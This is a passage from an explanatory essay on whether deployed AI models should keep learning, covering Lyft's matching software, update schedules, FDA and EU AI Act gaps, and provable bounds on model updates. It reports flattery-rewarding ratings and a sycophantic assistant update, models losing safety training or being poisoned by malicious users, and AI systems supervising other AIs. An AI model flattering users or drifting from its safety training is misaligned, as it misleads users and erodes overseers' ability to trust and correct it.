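Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, reply that keeping a model fixed only postpones the problem. They say a model may stop suiting the world it works in because its own actions change people's behaviour, outside conditions change, its owners' goals change, or situations arise that its training never covered. They argue that a system that still receives a useful measure of its success after release should keep learning from it.

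One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced software that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next passenger. The software let drivers complete millions more rides a year and added over $30 million in annual revenue. Lyft's team still found it hard to trust an algorithm that could update itself, and ran extensive experiments before using it everywhere.

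The argument is strongest where feedback is quick and reliable. Lyft soon knows whether a passenger got a ride, and one bad match does limited harm. Hospitals often learn late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right. Chatbot users can rate a response immediately, but their ratings can reward flattery. Behdin and colleagues are right that a fixed model can get worse, but a company can retrain it periodically and test each version before release, as change plans allow, instead of letting it update itself.

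The best interval between updates depends on how fast the model gets worse and how many bad updates the tests miss. Suppose a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month, and an update restores it. With thorough tests and an update every six months, accuracy averages 1.5 points below its best. Monthly updates with quicker tests reduce that gap to 0.25 points. But if a bad update lowers accuracy by ten points until the next one replaces it, the monthly schedule is worse overall when more than one update in eight is bad.

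### Applying this to a general assistant

A change plan relies on everyone knowing what the device is for. Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one kind of patient, and doctors can often check the result against tissue samples. People use a general assistant for tax questions, poems, medical worries and computer code, and many of their requests have no single right answer. If a developer listed 500 uses and tested each on 300 cases, as many as in the Fibresolve study, it would have to check 150,000 answers for every update. At the fastest pace of updates Cursor reports for its coding model, the developer would have to check 720,000 answers a day, and any uses missing from the list would still go untested.

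The FDA has encountered a version of this problem with generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing among fixed answers. The agency had authorised no generative AI devices by April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested companies could repeat standard tests after changing such a device and asked how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. An AI supervisor could check far more answers than people can, but someone would have to test the supervisor too, and retest it whenever it changed.

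The EU's AI Act faces a similar difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that plans its own steps and adapts as it works. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so most of the Act's duties, including those on feedback loops and human oversight, would not apply to them.

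Much AI safety policy depends on testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and choosing safeguards to match. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that continual learning could undermine this approach. A model that was safe when tested could later lose its safety training by accident, or a malicious user could feed it harmful data. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still support testing before release, but they also want monitoring afterward and rules for the companies and for the larger systems built around a model.

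They treat continual learning mainly as a future problem because most language models stay largely fixed after release, but some products already use it. Cursor has retrained a model several times a day, and agents can become less safe because of the notes they save, even when their weights stay the same. A rule that required new tests only when the weights changed would not cover those agents.

Several parts of a change plan could still work for an assistant. A developer could set pass marks before training and write full plans for narrower uses, such as answering questions about medicines. Version labels and comparisons with a fixed older version would also help, as they would with Cursor's model. None of these requires a complete list of what people might ask. But tests set in advance catch only the problems someone thought to test for. OpenAI's launch review in April 2025 had no test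 for sycophancy, so a plan built on the same tests would not have stopped the sycophantic update.

### What a proof can guarantee

Instead of testing each update after training, a developer could limit in advance how far any update may move the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start with a model that already meets a requirement, such as making mistakes in no more than 5% of cases. They then look for a region of possible weights, T, in which every model meets it too:

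average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

Here θ′ is a set of weights, x is an input and y is the right answer. The function φ measures how badly the model does, and δ is the highest average value of φ the developer will accept. If training produces weights outside the safe region, the software moves them to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a model had a single weight of 2.0 and the safe region ran from 1.8 to 2.3. If training produced 2.6, the software would use 2.3.

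The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so even data from a malicious user couldn't push the model outside the region. To preserve several old tasks, the developer can find a region for each and keep the weights where all the regions overlap.

It doesn't guarantee that the model will learn anything new. An update that changes nothing is safe by this definition, and a small region may leave little room for improvement. The largest possible region is too hard to compute, so the researchers search for simpler shapes that fit inside it. They also have to estimate the average from a limited sample of cases, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

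An average can also hide harm to a small group, as the compatibility score can. If a requirement allows a model to be wrong in 5% of all cases, and elderly patients make up 10% of all cases, the model could be wrong for half of the elderly patients and still meet the requirement.

Changing conditions are a harder problem. The proof covers only cases like those the developer sampled, but developers often update a model because new cases no longer resemble the old ones. A hospital could be certain that its software still worked for last year's patients without knowing how well it worked for this year's. The method also requires a property that software can score. The researchers tested it on tasks with right answers, such as classifying images and detecting hate speech. A developer would need a reliable measure of sycophancy before it could prove that an assistant would never become more sycophantic.

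*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) limits wrong decisions instead of changes to the weights. Its AI analyst judges one study after another while its method keeps changing. For each study, the analyst can act, decline to act, or pass the study to a human expert, where acting means doing something that needs strong evidence, such as announcing a discovery. The guarantees limit how often the analyst acts when it shouldn't, but not how often it misses a real discovery. They apply only where someone can define a wrong action in advance, which is much easier for a drug trial than for a conversation about a divorce.
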